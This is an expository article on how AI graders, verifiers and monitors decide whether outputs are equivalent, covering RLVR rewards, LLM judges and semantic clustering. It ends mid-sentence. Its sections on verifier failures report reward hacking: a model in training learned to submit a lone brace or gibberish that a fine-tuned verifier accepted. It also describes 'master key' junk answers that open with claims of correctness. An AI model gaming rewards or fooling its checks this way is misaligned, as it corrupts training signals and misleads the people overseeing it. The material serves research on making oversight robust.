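# How AI overseers decide whether two outputs or actions are equivalent

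## What it means for two outputs to be the same

An AI overseer is any person or system that grades, monitors or supplies the training signal for an AI model. The overseer is now usually another model, because AI systems produce far more text, code and actions than people can review. Much of its work is deciding whether two things count as the same. A grader compares an answer with the one in the answer key, a monitor compares what an agent did with what its user approved, and a program that collects new research ideas compares each one with those it already has.

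Many of these comparisons are easy, and the hard ones are hard mainly because whether two outputs are the same depends on the purpose of the comparison. Suppose somebody asks how long a ferry crossing takes and gets four replies: "3 hours", "180 minutes", "about three hours", and "3 hours, or 5 in winter". A program that compares characters would treat these as four different answers, although a summer passenger could use any of them. A winter passenger needs the fourth reply and would call the first one wrong. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, a study of programs that grade mathematics, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use the pair "3 hours" and "180 minutes" to illustrate what hand-written comparison rules tend to miss. Another of their pairs depends on the subject of the question, because 0.5π and 90° are the same angle, but outside geometry 0.5π and 90 are different numbers.

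With longer outputs, the verdict on whether two are the same can change more than once, depending on the standard. Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes, and Fürstenberg later gave a topological proof. As written, the two proofs reach the same conclusion but share no steps. A grader who only wants to know whether the theorem holds can treat them as interchangeable, but a teacher who set an exercise in topology cannot. Yet Straßburger points out in *The Problem of Proof Identity* that removing the auxiliary lemmas from Fürstenberg's proof, by writing out each lemma's proof where the lemma is used, yields Euclid's proof. So the two are the same proof by one standard that logicians take seriously. Wagner (2025) goes further in *This proof which is not one*, arguing that mathematical content alone often fails to settle which proof is which.

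### Seven notions of sameness

Overseers use at least seven notions of sameness, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

| Notion | Two outputs are the same if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same string | they match character by character | "0.5" and "0.5", but not "1/2" |
| Same answer | they answer the question in the same way | "secondary school" and "secondary school teachers", when the question asks which teachers are retiring |
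| Same meaning | each must be true whenever the other is | "Water is vital to human survival" and "Humans must have water to survive" |
| Same behaviour | as programs, they return the same result for every input | two different sorting programs |
| Same effect in the world | as actions, they leave things in the same state, in the respects that matter | deleting a file from a menu or by a typed command |
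| Duplicate | the second adds nothing to a collection that holds the first | two reports of one software bug |
| Equal quality | neither is better than the other | two good poems on different subjects |

The example about teachers comes from Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), who observe in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* that the two answers match only because the question has already mentioned teachers. The sentences about water come from Liu (2025), in *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*. Researchers usually define sameness of meaning by entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and two texts mean the same if each entails the other.

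Quicksort and mergesort, two standard methods of sorting a list, are equivalent in behaviour, because they return the same sorted list for any list of numbers. But their text and methods differ. Quicksort divides the list around a chosen element, while mergesort sorts the halves and then merges them. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* explains that many programs can express the same algorithm, and many algorithms can compute the same function. It also notes that whether two programs express the same algorithm is a subjective decision, and that no procedure can determine, for every pair of programs, whether they compute the same function.

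An overseer can usually treat identical text outputs as equivalent, but identical commands can have different effects. For example, an agent that twice runs a command to delete the oldest file in a folder deletes two different files.

### Equivalence relations and similarity

Mathematicians use the word "equivalence" for a relation with three properties. Every item matches itself (reflexivity). If a matches b, then b matches a (symmetry). If a matches b and b matches c, then a matches c (transitivity). A relation with all three properties sorts any collection into classes that do not overlap, and as Liu notes, a relation missing any of them does not. An overseer that counts how many samples gave each answer, or how many distinct ideas a set contains, assumes that such classes exist. Converting every item to a standard form and comparing the forms reliably produces them. For example, a rule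 that converts all durations to minutes before comparing them is an equivalence relation, even if it has other flaws.

Similarity comes in degrees. A program can turn it into a yes or no by setting a threshold, but the result is usually not transitive, meaning that two outputs can both match a third without matching each other. Suppose a checker accepts any two numbers no more than 0.015 apart, and the answers are 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02. Then 1.01 matches both of the others, but 1.00 and 1.02 differ by 0.02 and do not match. If the program groups answers by comparing each one with the first member of a group, the number of distinct answers depends on where it starts. Starting with 1.01 gives one group, while starting with 1.00 gives two, because 1.02 does not match 1.00. Rounding restores transitivity, but it can separate numbers that are closer together than those it groups. Rounding to one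 decimal place puts 0.96 with 1.04 and separates 1.04 from 1.06, although the second pair is much closer together.

The same thing happens when there is no number to round. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich argued in *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) that no equivalence relation captures the ordinary notion of "the same algorithm". One of their examples is again quicksort, which begins by picking a pivot, the element around which it divides the list. A common variant uses the median of three elements as the pivot. Using five instead hardly seems to make a new algorithm, and neither does going from five to seven. But if the number keeps growing until the pivot is the median of the entire list, few people would still call the result quicksort. They also argue that whether two algorithms count as the same depends on the purpose. Someone programming a phone can treat two algorithms as different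 because one uses more memory, while a mathematician citing their underlying idea in a proof would treat them as the same.

Symmetry can also fail, sometimes by design. Bulian and colleagues count a candidate answer as equivalent to the reference answer in the key if it could replace the reference without leaving out relevant information or adding anything misleading or excessively superfluous. In one of their examples, the question is why Warsaw's flora is so rich in species, and the reference is just "location". A candidate that describes Warsaw's location on the border of several big floral regions can replace it. The reverse substitution fails because it loses information. This rule is sensible for grading, but it is not an equivalence relation, so a program that used it to sort answers into groups could get different groups depending on which answer it took as the reference.

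Philosophers and psychologists encountered these difficulties much earlier. Goodman (2020), in *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*, a French translation of a 1972 essay, argues that any two things share some property, so calling them similar asserts nothing until one says in what respect. The word "similar" then becomes unnecessary, because one could simply state the shared property. The same applies to actions. Someone told to do again what they have just done may reasonably ask whether to swat another fly or repeat the same dance movement.

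Goodman also imagines three discs: one half red and half blue, one half blue and half yellow, and one half yellow and half red. Any two discs share a colour, but no colour appears on all three. Similarly, a judge (a language model that evaluates outputs) could approve every pair in a group of answers as equivalent even if no feature is common to all of them.

Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, gives a case with countries. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are near each other, and Cuba was similar to Russia in its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. Direction matters as well: people judge North Korea to be more like China than China is like North Korea. Tversky's model scores the similarity of a to b from their sets of features, A and B:

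S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

The first term raises the similarity score for features that a and b share. The second and third terms lower it for features that only a has and features that only b has, respectively. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and the weights θ, α and β can vary with the task. If α and β differ, a can be more similar to b than b is to a. The grading rule of Bulian and colleagues loosely fits this formula. With a as the candidate and b as the reference, the rule penalizes missing relevant facts but not added ones.

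If an overseer asks a judge only whether two answers "are equivalent", the judge has to choose what to compare and how much each difference matters. Written guidelines differ on this. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) instructs annotators to look for the same core meaning regardless of additional details, so a correct answer with a lot of padding passes. Under the rule of Bulian and colleagues, enough padding makes it fail. *PEDANTS* (2024), a method for grading answers to questions, allows extra information if it is true, and allows less detail than the reference if the essentials remain. None of these is the one correct definition of equivalence, but a judge's reported error rate means little unless the reader knows which definition the human labels followed.

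### Where overseers make these judgements

Answer checking is the most familiar use of equivalence judgments. A verifier is a program or model that checks an output against a reference answer, a test or a rule, and accepts or rejects it. Verifiers supply the reward in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes as a principal recipe for improving the reasoning of language models. The model writes several responses to one problem, and the verifier gives a reward of 1 to each response it accepts and 0 to the rest. In the most common version, the training algorithm compares each reward with the group's average, then makes responses above the average more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose the verifier accepts two of eight responses, so the average is 0.25, and one of the six it rejects gave "0.5" where the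 reference answer was "1/2". Training makes that correct response less likely, just as it does the five wrong ones.

RLVR does not use a reward model, which supplies the reward in older methods of training from human feedback. A reward model learns from people's preferences to score outputs or pick the better of two, so it can be used for tasks that have no answer key. If it compares pairs, it also needs a way to handle ties, where neither output is better.

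Other judgements of sameness are made without an answer key. In self-consistency, a program samples several answers to one question and takes the most common, so it must first group the answers that agree. Semantic entropy uses the same kind of grouping to measure how uncertain a model is. Developers remove duplicates from training data and from lists of ideas or bug reports. In a consistency check, an overseer tests whether a model's outputs on logically related questions contradict one another, without knowing any of the right answers.

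Methods of this last sort belong to scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise AI systems on tasks that their supervisors cannot reliably evaluate unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces the term to Amodei and colleagues, who in 2016 described the problem as how to use limited human oversight effectively. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues emphasized systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Proposals include debates between models and breaking a hard evaluation into parts that people can judge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes another, in which less capable systems oversee more capable ones. Overseers in this position often cannot check whether an answer is true, so they check whether several answers match one another.

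### False merges and false splits

An overseer makes a false merge when it judges two outputs or actions equivalent but they differ in the respect that matters. It makes a false split when it judges them different but they are the same in that respect. For a verifier, these are false positives and false negatives. Which respect matters depends on the task, so the same verdict can be right in one setting and wrong in another. For example, a grader can correctly treat quicksort and mergesort as equivalent if the task was to sort a list, but doing so is a false merge if the task was to implement mergesort.

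In RLVR, the false merge is usually the more dangerous error. A verifier that occasionally rejects a correct answer slows the model's learning, and one that always rejects a particular format may also teach the model to avoid that format. But when a verifier accepts a wrong answer, the model earns reward for it and produces more like it. This can lead to reward hacking, where the model gets high reward by exploiting flaws in the reward signal without doing the intended task. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives the example of code that passes the available tests but fails on inputs they omit. As a model writes more such code, its average reward can rise while its performance on the real task falls. The paper also proves that no monitor can detect such errors from the training record alone, because the record would look the same if every accepted response were correct.

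False splits can do more harm when a program chooses an answer by vote among samples. Suppose that three of ten samples are "1/2", three are "0.5" and four are "2". Comparing them as strings makes "2" the winner with four votes, whereas comparing their values makes one half the winner, six to four. A false merge in such a vote hides real disagreement, so the model looks more certain than it is.

When an overseer looks for duplicates, whether a false split or a false merge is worse depends on the purpose of the search. A developer who wants to keep test questions out of the training data should worry more about false splits, since a reworded question that slips through spoils the test, while deleting one unrelated training example does little harm. False merges are worse for someone collecting reports of security holes, because they discard the report of a second, genuine hole, whereas a false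 split wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time.

A monitor that mistakes an unauthorised payment for the one the user approved lets it go through. If the monitor fails to recognise the approved payment, it only interrupts the user to ask. One unnecessary interruption does little harm, but people who see hundreds of pointless warnings tend to stop reading them, and then they let bad payments through as well.

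## Same answer: comparing a response with a reference

To check responses against reference answers, developers mostly use hand-written rules when the answers are short and formal, and language models when the wording varies. Some verifiers combine the two.

### Rule-based verifiers

A rule-based verifier first has to find the answer in a response that may be thousands of words long. In mathematics, models are usually told to put their final answer in a box, using a LaTeX command. The checker in *Concise-9B* (2026) reads only the last box. It also replaces the letter of a multiple-choice option with the option's text, so that a model isn't penalized for writing out its choice.

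Suppose the reference is three quarters, written as a LaTeX fraction, and the model has boxed "0.750". The verifier normalises both answers by removing differences that should never matter, such as extra spaces. The verifier described in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) accepts immediately if the normalised strings are identical, as they are for "p-q" and "p - q". The fraction and the decimal are still different strings, so the verifier has to parse them. The Math-Verify library turns each one into a symbolic expression, and the algebra program SymPy tests whether the expressions are equal. In this example they are, so the verifier accepts the answer.

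Any of these steps can fail. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) told 36 open models to end every response with "Final answer:" and the answer. Llama-3 70B, one of the largest, broke this format on more than 60% of open-ended mathematics problems, so a grader based on pattern matching underestimated its accuracy by 30 percentage points. With Qwen-3 32B on multiple-choice questions, the grader nearly always found the answer but often failed to match it with the reference. This lowered the model's measured accuracy by 24 points and its ranking by about 18 places.

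Small choices in the rules can greatly change which answers a verifier accepts. Gupta and Joshi report an audit that gave four configurations of widely used mathematics verifiers the same rewrites of reference answers, all mathematically identical to the originals. Acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on half of the rewrites. In one configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on inputs it was supposed to handle.

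The same audit found a rule that erred in the other direction, accepting answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger. A tolerance of one part in 10,000 would have this effect. That may be sensible for a physical measurement, but if the answer to a counting problem is 12,870, 12,871 is wrong. The right tolerance depends on the question and is often unstated. According to *AutoVerifier* (2026), recent work on model-based verifiers has treated such ambiguous thresholds as out of scope.

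Adding rules helps, but no set of rules can settle every case. In 1968 the mathematician Daniel Richardson proved this for a fairly ordinary class of expressions. They are built from rational numbers, π, the natural logarithm of 2 and a variable x, using addition, subtraction, multiplication, composition, and the sine, exponential and absolute-value functions. No algorithm can decide, for every such expression, whether it equals zero for all values of x. Two expressions are equal exactly when their difference is zero, so no algorithm can decide equality for every pair either.

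This limit rarely matters for the answers in current training sets. For instance, a program can always decide whether two polynomials are equal by expanding both and comparing the coefficients. Most missed matches come from notation or context. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the answer is the number of points inside an n-sided polygon where its diagonals cross. The reference is the standard symbol for the number of ways to choose four things from n, and the response is the formula written out, n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24. In another, the answer is an angle, the reference is π/4 and the response is 45°.

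To measure how often this happens, Huang and colleagues took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics training sets and collected two responses to each problem, 8,000 in all. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled whether each response matched the reference. Two people checked a sample of 1,000 labels, including some from a fifth set on general science, and nearly always agreed with GPT-4o (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.93).

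The researchers then ran three popular rule-based verifiers on the responses of one strong model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct, was about 99% or higher on all four mathematics sets. Recall, the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts, was lower:

| Verifier | Math | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified (general science) |
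|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

The Verl verifier, which mostly compares strings, had the lowest recall on every set. On general science, two of the three verifiers rejected more than half of the correct answers.

Recall also fell as the answering model got stronger. The Hugging Face verifier accepted only 92% of the correct responses from two models trained to reason at length, a clearly lower share than from weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to stronger models solving harder problems, whose answers are more complicated and harder for the rules to match. If so, the false splits fall disproportionately on the correct responses that are most important to reward in training.

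Even when a verifier's recall is around 90%, many of the responses it rejects can be correct. Suppose 80 of 100 responses are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of the correct ones and none of the incorrect ones. It rejects 28 responses, of which 8, or 29%, are correct. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, of which 38.5% were correct.

### Model-based and hybrid verifiers

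Outside mathematics, a correct answer can often be worded in too many ways for rules to cover. If the reference is "Federal Bureau of Investigation", for example, the grader should also accept "the FBI" and "F.B.I." In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) therefore used a language model to compare free-text forecasts with the reference answers.

Such a verifier consists of a model and a prompt. In one prompt, Huang and colleagues told the model to "determine if the Extracted Answer is mathematically equivalent to the Ground Truth Answer". They then supplied the two answers and asked for a 1 if the answers were equivalent and a 0 if they were not, or if the extracted answer was nonsense. Given π/4 and 45°, a small reasoning model multiplied 45 by π/180, got π/4 and returned 1.

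This prompt leaves out the question. Huang and colleagues omitted the question for models without special training as verifiers because including it made them overthink. Leaving it out is harmless for most mathematics but not for answers whose meaning depends on what was asked. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a small verifier with and without the question, its accuracy on mathematics was 93.9% either way. On questions about a passage of text, leaving the question out lowered accuracy from 89.2% to 84.2%.

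Model-based verifiers tend to accept too many wrong answers, while rule-based verifiers tend to reject too many correct ones, though not always. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi also cite a reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, that rejected 39.2% of correct answers and accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones.

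A hybrid verifier is meant to keep the precision of rules while recovering some of the recall. The rules run first, and a language model checks only the responses they reject. Huang and colleagues paired the Hugging Face rules with a reasoning model of 1.5 billion parameters. On its own, that model accepted only 72% to 78% of correct responses, because its reasoning led it to reject easy matches. Adding it to the rules raised recall by about three points on each mathematics set. Precision stayed near 99% on three of the sets and fell to about 95% on the hardest, Skywork-OR1.

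These differences also affected training. The researchers trained an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the DeepscaleR problems, using different verifiers to supply the reward. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0 before training to 55.0 with the rules alone and to 57.3 with the hybrid. The hybrid's 2.3-point lead took about a quarter more training time, and longer training did not close the gap. In general science, where the rules miss more, a hybrid with a different model led by 3.6 points.

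### A more accurate verifier that failed in training

Huang and colleagues next fine-tuned the hybrid's small reasoning model for verification, using about 20,000 of its own judgements that agreed with GPT-4o's. On the responses the rules had rejected, the model's recall rose from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73.

The improved verifier was worse as a source of reward. After about 450 training steps, the reward suddenly rose. As a check on the reward, GPT-4o graded responses to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint, and its grades fell steeply while the verifier's rose. The model in training had learned to submit a single character, such as an opening brace, or a long run of gibberish, which the verifier often accepted. The best checkpoint before the collapse averaged 55.6, barely above the 55.0 achieved with the rules alone. On Skywork-OR1, training with the fine-tuned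 verifier gave a score of 55.5, against 58.7 with the rules.

The rules in a hybrid do not prevent this, because they can accept a response but cannot reject one outright. A lone brace fails the rules and goes to the language model, which makes the final decision. The earlier accuracy test did not reveal the problem because it used responses from models that had never trained against this verifier, and such models seldom give a lone brace as the answer to a mathematics problem.

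To look for these weaknesses directly, the researchers wrote 13 kinds of junk answer and tried them on 471 problems. The fine-tuned verifier accepted 35% of those that opened with a phrase such as an assurance that they were correct, up from 22% before fine-tuning. Larger models generally did better, but Qwen2.5-Math-72B still accepted 38% of one kind. Researchers call the most widely effective junk answers "master keys".

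Discriminative verifiers, which return a verdict directly, were much harder to fool than generative verifiers, which write out their reasoning first. One discriminative verifier, xVerify-3B, accepted about 1% or less of each of the main kinds of junk. In a full training run, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades, and performance did not collapse. Huang and colleagues suggest that a junk answer can steer a generative verifier's written reasoning, which a discriminative verifier doesn't produce. They also think training on yes-or-no verdicts teaches a model to ignore irrelevant features of the text.

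Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence for discriminative verifiers comes from one family of models and a single training run. Also, not every vulnerable generative verifier failed. The small reasoning model accepted a lot of junk before its fine-tuning, yet no exploitation appeared when it supplied the reward. A separately developed generative verifier accepted 28.5% of one kind of junk, but it also caused no visible problems in training, and it performed better than the rules on Skywork-OR1. A weakness does damage only if the model in training finds it, and Huang and colleagues suspect that the model they trained was not capable enough to find some of the weaknesses.

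### Judging truth when asked about a match

Even when no one is trying to fool it, a model-based verifier can mistakenly judge whether a response is true, when its task is only to judge whether the response matches the reference. This can happen because the verifier usually has some knowledge of the subject.

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) separated these two questions by replacing correct references with false ones. For example, the original reference for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* is Shere Khan, and the swapped one is Bing Russell, an actor. For each test question, the researchers also generated two full-sentence responses, one giving the original answer and one giving the swapped answer. This makes four pairings of reference and response. A judge that follows the reference accepts the two pairings that agree and rejects the two that do not,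 regardless of whether the reference is true.

They tested 13 judges on questions from four datasets. In the random version of the test, the false reference was another answer of the same type from the same dataset, as in the Bing Russell example. In the plausible version, GPT-5 invented a believable wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for five of the judges under random swaps on NQ-Open, a set of general-knowledge questions.

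| Judge | Original reference, original answer (accept) | Original reference, swapped answer (reject) | Swapped reference, original answer (reject) | Swapped reference, swapped answer (accept) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.5 | 98.5 | 91.7 | 26.8 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.9 | 98.1 | 88.7 | 50.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 99.7 | 88.1 | 64.6 | 74.9 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.4 | 98.1 | 83.6 | 98.2 |
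| GPT-5 | 99.7 | 97.1 | 92.6 | 98.7 |

GPT-4o rejected 73% of the responses that restated the swapped reference, and 86% of them on SciQ, a set of science questions. These should have been the easiest matches, because the same name appeared in both the response and the reference.

GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B made hardly any such errors. Their errors under a swapped reference were mostly false merges, where they accepted the true answer although it did not match the reference. Qwen-3-4B, a smaller reasoning model, made this error often, in effect accepting responses that either matched the reference or were true. On SciQ, it correctly accepted 93% of the responses that restated the reference, but it also accepted the true answer against a false reference 76% of the time.

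Several further results suggest that the judge's own knowledge causes these errors. When the researchers used the judge's mistaken answer as the swapped reference, the drop in accuracy nearly vanished. The drop was larger when the swapped name belonged to a famous person than to an obscure one, and smaller for questions about facts that change quickly, on which a model's knowledge is presumably less firm. The researchers also read 50 cases that GPT-4o judged correctly at first but got wrong when asked to reason step by step. In all 50, GPT-4o overrode the reference with facts from memory in its written reasoning. In the Jungle Book example, the judge wrote that the reference was incorrect and that the response repeated it, then marked the response wrong.

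Better instructions helped only partly. Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced the accuracy drop on NQ-Open from 37 to 23 points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning narrowed the drop for plausible swaps but widened it for random swaps on three of the four datasets.

Training a judge to reason seems to reduce the problem a great deal, although prompting an older model to reason does not. GPT-5 lost only 2.8 points on NQ-Open where GPT-4o lost 37, and the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B lost about 7 where the standard version lost 29. Lee and colleagues conclude that the problem persists as judges become more capable, and their results do show that larger models of the same kind are no more reliable. The problem probably matters most for the small, cheap models that developers often use as verifiers in training, where running a stronger judge on millions of responses would be expensive.

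### When the reference is wrong

A judge may not always be right to defer to the reference, because references contain many errors. A careful human grader who found "Bing Russell" in the answer key would suspect a mistake, and would often be right to. Gupta and Joshi cite studies that found wrong references for 11% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, and annotation errors in 62% of a sample of database questions. In another study, researchers built a set of deliberately wrong labels from a model's answers that had been marked incorrect, but 16.4% of them were correct, because either the original reference was incomplete or the equivalence check had failed.

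*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in the verifiers of a single software benchmark. Twenty-four made the verifier reject correct work. The researchers had at first blamed the model for all but one of the 28. One defect was found because three models independently produced foreign-currency figures that matched each other to the last bit but contradicted the reference. The reference contained a scale factor that the specification never defined. A standard check had missed such errors because it ran the reference program through a verifier whose expected answers came from that program.

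A reference can also be correct but incomplete. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, discuss a conversation in which someone asks which state besides Bohemia ruled Silesia. Greater Moravia, the early Polish state and the Holy Roman Empire are all good answers. A verifier whose reference lists only one of them will reject the other two. Saparina and Lapata instead store a set of answers. For an ambiguous question, the reward is the share of the set that the response covers. For an unambiguous one, the reward falls with each additional answer, so that a model cannot get a high reward by listing everything.

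Lee and colleagues argue that judges should defer strictly to the reference because facts change and judges' knowledge goes out of date. A judge trained two years ago may be confidently wrong about who holds an office today. Some tests also deliberately use counterfactual references. The instructions in their study asked for a comparison with the reference, so a judge that did something else had not followed them, even if its view had merit.

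The stronger reason for deferring to the reference is that a judge's verdicts become impossible to interpret if it corrects the reference without saying so. When it rejects a response, the developer cannot tell whether the response failed to match the reference or the judge disagreed with both. If it also sometimes accepts true answers that do not match, a measured accuracy of 90% does not mean that 90% of responses match the reference, or that 90% are true. The simplest remedy is to ask the judge separately whether the response matches the reference and whether the reference seems wrong. The developer can use the first verdict for the score and have a person look into the second. Agreement among models, as in the currency example, is a good reason to inspect a reference but not to overrule it automatically, because models often make the same mistakes.

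### Extra and missing detail

Many responses neither match the reference exactly nor contradict it, because they contain more or less information than it does. Bulian and colleagues require that a response be able to replace the reference without losing relevant information or adding anything misleading. When the question was which acquired condition causes immunodeficiency and the reference was "HIV/AIDS", their raters also accepted "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication". But if the reference describes a typical feature of southern California's weather as "infrequent rain", the answer "rain" would fail this test because it omits "infrequent".

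People apply this rule fairly consistently. Bulian and colleagues collected more than 23,000 judgements, and two raters of the same pair agreed 92% of the time. The researchers avoided the word "equivalent" in their instructions because people interpret it in different ways. The raters accepted 55% of the test answers that did not match a reference word for word.

Counting shared words is a poor substitute for such judgements. The usual measure, token F1, runs from 0 for no shared words to 1 for complete overlap. It gives "Napoleon" a score of 0 when the reference is "Napoleon's", because these count as different words. Yet it gives "P is not equal to NP" a score of 0.84 against "NP is not equal to co-NP", which is a different claim in the theory of computation. The measure is also symmetric, so it gives the same score whether a response adds a detail or leaves it out.

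Language models follow the asymmetric rule only if the prompt directs them to the right text. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared several ways of prompting judges. One common method has the judge split the response into separate claims and check each against the reference. This finds false additions but doesn't list what the response left out. When Zhang gave judges responses that covered only half the reference, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 56% of them as incomplete and GPT-4.1 only 16%. When the judges instead split the reference into claims and looked for each one in the response, the figures rose to 95% and 87%.

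But splitting the reference is not always better. On questions about popular misconceptions, where the wrong answers contradict the reference, splitting the response worked about as well. Zhang also labelled 60 responses by a looser standard. One response to a question about the Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution gave only the date of ratification, while the reference also covered its passage. The strict standard counted this as incomplete, but Zhang accepted it. Under Zhang's own labels the order of the methods reversed, though the differences were only a few responses. A developer therefore has to decide whether the reference lists everything required or is just an example of a good answer before choosing how the judge should compare.

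Extra detail also brings back the problem of the judge's own knowledge. A reference that gives only "HIV/AIDS" cannot confirm or refute the claim about medication, so the judge needs another source to decide whether the addition is misleading. Bulian and colleagues gave their raters the Wikipedia passage that contained the answer. A judge without such a passage must rely on memory, even though it should not use memory to overrule the reference. An instruction to use only the reference, like the one Lee and colleagues tried, therefore conflicts with a rule that rewards true additions unless the prompt specifies which source to use for each part of the response.

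### Small trained matchers

Comparing two answers is easier than answering the question, so it may not need a large model. Bulian and colleagues used the human judgements they had collected to train a version of BERT, a 2018 language model that classifies text rather than generating it. The trained model approximated the raters' judgements significantly better than token F1 did.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues brought this approach up to date in April 2026. Their matcher has 210 million parameters, a small fraction of the size of most language models that serve as judges. It reads the question, the response and the reference, and returns a probability that the response is correct. They trained it on about a million examples that a much larger model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, had labelled, and then tested it on responses from 36 models to 15 benchmarks:

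| Type of question | Pattern matching | Small matcher |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8% | 97.7% |
| Questions about a passage | 73.0% | 89.2% |
| Open-ended mathematics | 87.3% | 93.9% |

Overall, the matcher did about as well as general-purpose judges up to 70 times its size, and it takes about a fifth of a second per response on a laptop processor. Its advantage over pattern matching was smallest, at one or two points, on recent problems from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are all whole numbers.

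The comparison with large judges slightly favors the matcher. The same model produced the training and test labels, so the matcher could learn that model's habits, while the other judges could not. People disagreed with those labels 2.5% of the time, so differences of a point or two are hard to interpret. The matcher's advantage over pattern matching is much larger and is not in doubt.

Using the matcher only when pattern matching found no answer lost most of the benefit. Accuracy on questions about a passage rose only from 73.0% to 75.2%, because in most errors the patterns had found the answer but compared it badly with the reference. A hybrid therefore works better if it sends every response the rules reject to the model, as Huang and colleagues' design does.

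A small classifier like this is a discriminative verifier, like xVerify, so it might also be harder to exploit than a judge that writes out its reasoning. It has less room to store facts that could conflict with a reference. But Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested it only as a grader of ordinary responses, not as a reward in training, where it would face responses that a model had optimised to pass.

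## Same meaning: grouping a model's own samples

When no reference answer exists, an overseer can ask a model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Widely differing answers suggest that the model is guessing. But answers that agree are often worded differently, so a program has to group them by meaning before it can count them.

Suppose a model answers the question "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times. Five answers are correct, in three wordings: "Canberra" (twice), "It's Canberra" (twice) and "The capital is Canberra" (once). Three are "Sydney" and two are "Melbourne". A program that matches exact strings counts five different answers and picks "Sydney", the most common, with three votes. If the program groups the answers by meaning instead, it counts three different answers and picks Canberra, with five votes.

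### Two-way entailment and greedy clustering

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced what became the usual test. The program puts two answers in the same group, or semantic cluster, if each entails the other. It checks this with a natural language inference (NLI) model, a small classifier that takes two texts and predicts whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. To compare "Canberra" with "The capital is Canberra", the program first attaches the question to both answers, because "Canberra" alone is not a statement and so entails nothing. It then runs the classifier in both directions and groups the answers only if both results are "entailment". An answer that also said Canberra was founded in 1913 would go in a separate group, because it entails the shorter answers but they do not entail it.

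Ten answers make 45 pairs, and checking every pair in both directions takes 90 runs of the classifier. The clustering algorithm needs far fewer because it is greedy, meaning that it places answers one at a time and doesn't revisit earlier choices. The first answer starts a cluster. The program compares each later answer with one member of each existing cluster, adds it to the first cluster that matches, and starts a new one if none does. If the first four samples are "Canberra", "Sydney", "It's Canberra" and "Melbourne", then "It's Canberra" joins "Canberra", while "Sydney" and "Melbourne" each start a new cluster. In this example, sorting all ten answers takes 14 comparisons, or 28 runs.

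Comparing a sample with only one member of each cluster is safe if the relation is transitive, as Kuhn and colleagues assume. A classifier's judgments may not be transitive, and then the clusters can depend on the order of the samples, as they did for the numbers 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02. The order can even decide the vote. *Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) describes a rule for dates in which a missing month or day matches anything, so "2000" matches both 1 January 2000 and 2 February 2000. If "2000" comes first, all three answers go into one cluster. If it comes last, it joins whichever full date came earlier, and that date wins two to one.

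A program can avoid this problem by comparing every sample with one fixed answer. Chejarla's own method uses the answer the model gives when it picks the most likely next word at each step. Similarly, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?*, ask a vision model the same question about an image several times, pick one reply at random, and have a language model judge how many of the others mean the same. This approach doesn't require equivalence to be transitive, but it also doesn't show whether the answers that failed to match agree with one another, which matters because five answers that are all "Sydney" are more worrying than five that name different cities.

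### The vote and the entropy

The vote came first. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had a model write several chains of reasoning for one problem, then ignored the reasoning and kept the answer that the most chains reached. If the sampled answers are a₁ to aₙ, the winner is the answer a that maximises

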